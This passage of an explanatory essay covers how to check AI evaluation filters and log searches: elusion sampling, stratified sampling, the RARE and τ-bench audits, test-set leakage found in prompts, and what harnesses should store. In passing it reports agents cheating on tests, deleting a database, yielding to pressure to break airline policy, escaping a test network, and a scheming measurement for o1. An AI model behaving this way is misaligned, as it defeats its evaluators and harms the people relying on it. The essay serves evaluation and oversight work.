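Suppose a developer reads 300 rejected transcripts and finds no true cases. The 95% upper limit on e, the share of rejected transcripts that are true cases, is then about 3/300, or 1%. If the filter rejected 50,000 transcripts, it could have missed about 500 true cases. If it kept 200 true cases, coverage could be as low as 200/700, or about 29%.

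To show that coverage is at least 80%, the developer would have to show that the filter missed at most 50 cases, or 0.1% of the pile. That requires a sample of about 3,000 with no true cases in it. Even a filter with 90% coverage would usually fail this test, because it misses about 22 cases and the sample has roughly a 74% chance of including at least one of them.

A much smaller sample is enough to detect a bad filter. In the lying-agent example, if 1,000 transcripts pass the keyword filter, the 9,000 rejected ones contain 90 of the 100 lies, an elusion rate of 1%. A sample of 300 rejected transcripts will include three of these lies on average, and at least one about 95% of the time. If it includes three, the estimated coverage is 10%, with a wide 95% interval from about 4% to 35%, but the filter is unusable even at 35%.

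Legal practice often ignores the size of the discard pile. The plaintiffs in the Rockford case asked for a sample with a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents. Grossman and Cormack call the popularity of this sample size specious, since a margin of two percentage points is useless for a quantity that is 2% or less. The court's order also quotes a 2012 article that treats an elusion rate under 5% as reasonable. In a pile of 50,000, a 5% rate would mean 2,500 missed documents, and with 200 found, coverage would be 7%. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, instead calculates the sample size from the number found, the size of the discard pile, the lowest acceptable recall and the expected elusion rate.

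#### Errors by the people who read the sample

The calculation also depends on F being correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall. If only 120 of the 200 cases in the example are true positives, coverage could be as low as 19% instead of 29%.

Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend sampling every pile. Their protocol takes 400 documents that the reviewers labelled relevant, 400 that the reviewers rejected and 1,600 that software had excluded before the review. If a keyword search came first, the protocol adds 1,600 documents that the search excluded. An independent reviewer labels the combined, shuffled samples without knowing which pile each document came from. If none of the 1,600 documents excluded by software is relevant, the upper limit on the elusion rate for that pile is 0.23%. (The 3/n rule gives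 0.19% because it uses a one-sided limit.) Sampling each pile separately also shows which stage loses relevant documents.

Readers make mistakes too. According to Grossman and Cormack, when two equally competent teams review the same documents, one team will agree with no more than about 70% of the other's "relevant" labels. If a reader mistakes 1% of honest transcripts for lies, a sample of 300 transcripts that a perfect filter excluded will appear to contain about three lies, as many as with the broken filter. A second reader should therefore check every apparent lie. Readers can also miss lies, and a developer can measure how often by planting a few in the sample.

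### Stratified sampling when true cases are rare

Suppose the discard pile of 50,000 transcripts contains 100 missed lies. A random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 55% of the time. The developer can do better by dividing the pile into strata, groups in which lies are more or less likely. For example, a longer keyword list, too broad to serve as a filter, might mark 2,000 of the rejected transcripts as doubtful. The developer could then draw 200 transcripts from the doubtful group and 100 from the other 48,000. If 80 of the 100 lies are in the doubtful group, the 200 transcripts drawn from it will contain eight lies on average and will almost never contain none.

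The developer then has to scale up each stratum separately:

estimated missed cases = Σ N_h × k_h / n_h,

where N_h is the size of stratum h, n_h the number sampled from it and k_h the number of true cases found there. With eight lies in the first sample and none in the second, the estimate is 2,000 × 8/200 + 48,000 × 0/100 = 80. Treating the 300 as one random sample would give 8/300 × 50,000, or about 1,333.

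Stratifying gives less information about the larger group. If a sample of 100 transcripts from that group contains no lies, the upper limit on the rate is about 3%, so up to 1,440 of the group's 48,000 transcripts could still contain lies. The plain random sample would have limited the missed lies in the whole pile to 500 if it had found none. Stratifying helps the developer find missed cases where they suspect them, but ruling them out elsewhere still requires a large sample there.

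### A filter that rejects good items on purpose

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a check of both the items a filter keeps and those it discards. RARE is a method for building benchmarks that test whether software can find the right passages in large collections of similar documents, such as patents. A language model extracts single facts from the documents, and a filter discards facts that are incomplete or trivial. A model then writes questions from the remaining facts, and a second filter discards questions that fail any of five tests, for example because they give away the answer.

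Eight researchers checked 480 items, 240 from each filter, half accepted and half rejected. Each judged 60 items by the same criteria as the model, and the group discussed roughly 17 of them.

| | Fact filter | Question filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected items checked | 120 | 120 |
| Acceptable according to people | 51 (42.5%) | 59 (49.2%) |
| Accepted items checked | 120 | 120 |
| Flawed according to people | 8 (6.7%) | 12 (10.0%) |

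Close to half of the items the filters rejected were good. Cho and Lee accept this because they would rather lose some valid content than keep flawed questions, which would damage the benchmark directly. They report the flawed items that passed the filters as 4.2% of all 480 items, or 20 items. Those 20 make up 8.3% of the 240 accepted items, which are the only ones that could enter a benchmark.

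Half the sample was rejected items by design, which affects the recall figures. Cho and Lee report that the fact filter catches 89.6% of flawed facts, but that would hold for the whole process only if the filter rejects about half of what it receives. If it rejected 10%, the same error rates among accepted and rejected facts would mean that it catches about 49%, because it would accept most facts, including many of the flawed ones.

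This reasoning suits a benchmark whose makers can generate more questions. Losing a question then does little harm, unless the filter tends to discard the harder ones. An evaluation that counts lies in real transcripts has a fixed set of cases, and a lost one can't be replaced. If the acceptable items in RARE's discard pile were transcripts with lies, the filter would be removing the cases the evaluation is meant to count. A safety filter usually needs the opposite bias, letting through many honest transcripts so that it loses very few lies, since a false alarm only takes time to read.

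### The case for reading agents' logs

An evaluation also discards information when it reduces a run to a pass or a fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that such scores can't support the conclusions people draw from them. An agent that repairs a program may have understood the fault or copied the fix from the project's later history. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability or because its computer is missing a software package. In one security evaluation, installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%. A score also can't distinguish an agent that fails through a typing error from one that fails by deleting a branch of the code.

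They propose four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis should establish. It might be whether the score reflects ability, whether the ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous.
2. Confirm that the logs contain what this question needs.
3. Write precise instructions for labelling the logs, then compare the labels with human ones on logs that played no part in writing the instructions. This comparison should draw on every class of label.
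4. Relate the labels to the outcomes, starting with how often each behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, cheating has not raised the score much.

The choice in the first principle determines which errors matter most. When an evaluator searches for cases where an agent deleted a database, the search will flag few logs, and a person can easily dismiss the false alarms. The evaluator should therefore try to miss as few real cases as possible.

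Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark needs these checks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer. That seems right, and the incidents in which agents got out of a test network on their own support it.

#### Half of the airline tasks were flawed

Their main example is the airline part of τ-bench, which has 50 tasks and for which they had results from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones. They used these to write instructions for two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and afterwards checked every task by hand.

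They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is pass^5, the estimated probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task.

These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so removing that half of the benchmark nearly doubled the score. The 40.0% covers only the 25 sound tasks and doesn't show what the agents would score if somebody repaired the other 25, which might be easier or harder.

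The search also covered only failed runs, because its instructions tell the judge to stop at any run that isn't marked as a failure. It can therefore find tasks that wrongly fail good agents, but not tasks that wrongly pass bad ones. τ-bench's airline tasks are known to include some that pass bad agents, since an agent that does nothing passes 38% of them. Some of the 40.0% may therefore be undeserved.

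The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in.

#### Test questions inside the prompt

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publicly compares agents on nine benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. For τ-bench's airline tasks, they used an agent from the benchmark's official code repository that puts worked examples into the model's prompt. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, they searched the logs with Docent, which uses language models to look for behaviour that a user describes. They found that the file of worked examples contained examples from the benchmark's test set, so they dropped all of this agent's results.

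Kapoor and colleagues say that looking only at final scores would never have exposed the leak. Comparing the example file with the list of test tasks could have exposed it in seconds, before the first run, at least if the examples were exact copies. The log search was valuable because nobody had thought to make that comparison.

### A log search has its own selector

A tool that searches logs flags some of them, and people usually read only those. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of flagged logs from three benchmarks by hand and report precision of 87%, 100% and 94%. They chose to measure precision because confirming a flag is much easier than proving that a long transcript contains nothing that should have been flagged.

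Their reason is understandable, but precision doesn't measure how many relevant logs the search missed. The 100% refers to 31 logs from CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research, that the search flagged as showing the agent checking its own work. It would still be 100% if the search had missed most of the other logs in which an agent did so. The 79% precision of Blair and Maron's searchers had the same limitation.

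Failing to flag some logs can also distort comparisons. On CORE-Bench, agents succeeded in 30% of the runs flagged for self-checking and 26.5% of the unflagged runs. If the agent checked its work in many of the unflagged runs, the real difference could be larger or smaller than 3.5 percentage points.

Kirgis and colleagues could measure recall on τ-bench because people had labelled all 50 tasks. Most evaluations have too many logs for people to label them all. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 flawed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the flawed ones. The labellers started from the models' flags, which may have influenced them. But Sonnet also flagged all 24 tasks that a team at Amazon had independently listed as flawed.

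In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested an automated search against known faults in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark's maintainers had published corrections for 21 faults. The search read the tasks and the logs of agents' runs, but not the corrections, and found 14 of the faults, or 17 counting partial matches. A recall of 14 out of 21 has a 95% interval of about 43% to 85%. This figure covers only the kind of fault that the maintainers noticed, so it excludes faults that are hard for both people and software to see.

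#### Reading unflagged logs at random

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that log analysis only creates another evaluation problem, because somebody then has to evaluate the judge that reads the logs. They answer that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that even an imperfect search is worth doing. Their answer doesn't show how much a particular search has missed.

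A better answer is to apply the elusion test to the search by reading a random sample of the logs it didn't flag. Because the sample is random, it doesn't share the search's blind spots. Suppose a search flags 100 of 2,000 logs and a person confirms the behaviour in 90 of them. The person then reads 100 of the 1,900 unflagged logs, chosen at random, and finds the behaviour in two. That suggests the search missed 38 logs, so its estimated recall is 90/128, or 70%. Because the sample turned up only two cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 40% to 95%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 90/92, or 98%, because it treats the 1,900 unflagged logs as if there were only 100.

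The reader shouldn't know which logs the search flagged, and at least some of the reading should be open-ended, because a person may notice problems that the search instructions don't describe. The researchers who had measured a large scheming gap for o1 discovered by reading transcripts that it was false. Reading is slow, since a long run can contain thousands of actions. If the evaluators sample only parts of long logs, they have to choose those parts at random too, because a reader who always starts at the final answer will miss whatever happened earlier.

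### What the harness has to store

A later search can't find anything the harness didn't save. A random sample also misses any run that isn't on the list it is drawn from. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs missed an incident because the run was not among them.

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into everything the agent received, everything it did and everything it produced, including the grading. The table adds the cases the filter rejected and details of the model's host.

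| Later question | What the harness must have stored |
|---|---|
| Did the filter reject true cases? | The full text of each rejected case, the rule that rejected it and the version of the filter |
| Did the prompt contain test material? | The exact text sent to the model, with the system prompt and any examples |
| Did the agent fail, or did its environment? | Tool calls and their results, error messages, and the reason the run ended |
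| Did the scorer judge the right thing? | The scorer's input, its instructions and its verdict |
| Which model answered? | The host, the reported model version, the settings and the time of each call |

Identifiers and hashes can show that a case is missing, but a reader needs its text to decide whether the filter should have kept it. Similarly, if a harness logs only the name of a prompt template, a leaked example in the finished prompt will not appear in the log.

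The time of each call matters because a model can change while its name stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the newer version was released. If the log records the time of each call, an evaluator can at least separate the results from before and after the change.

Some of this material is private, and publishing it could leak test questions into the training of future models. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. When a company can't keep every rejected conversation, the harness can save a random sample at the moment of rejection and count all the rejections. The developer has to choose the sample size in advance, because conversations that weren't saved can't be read later.
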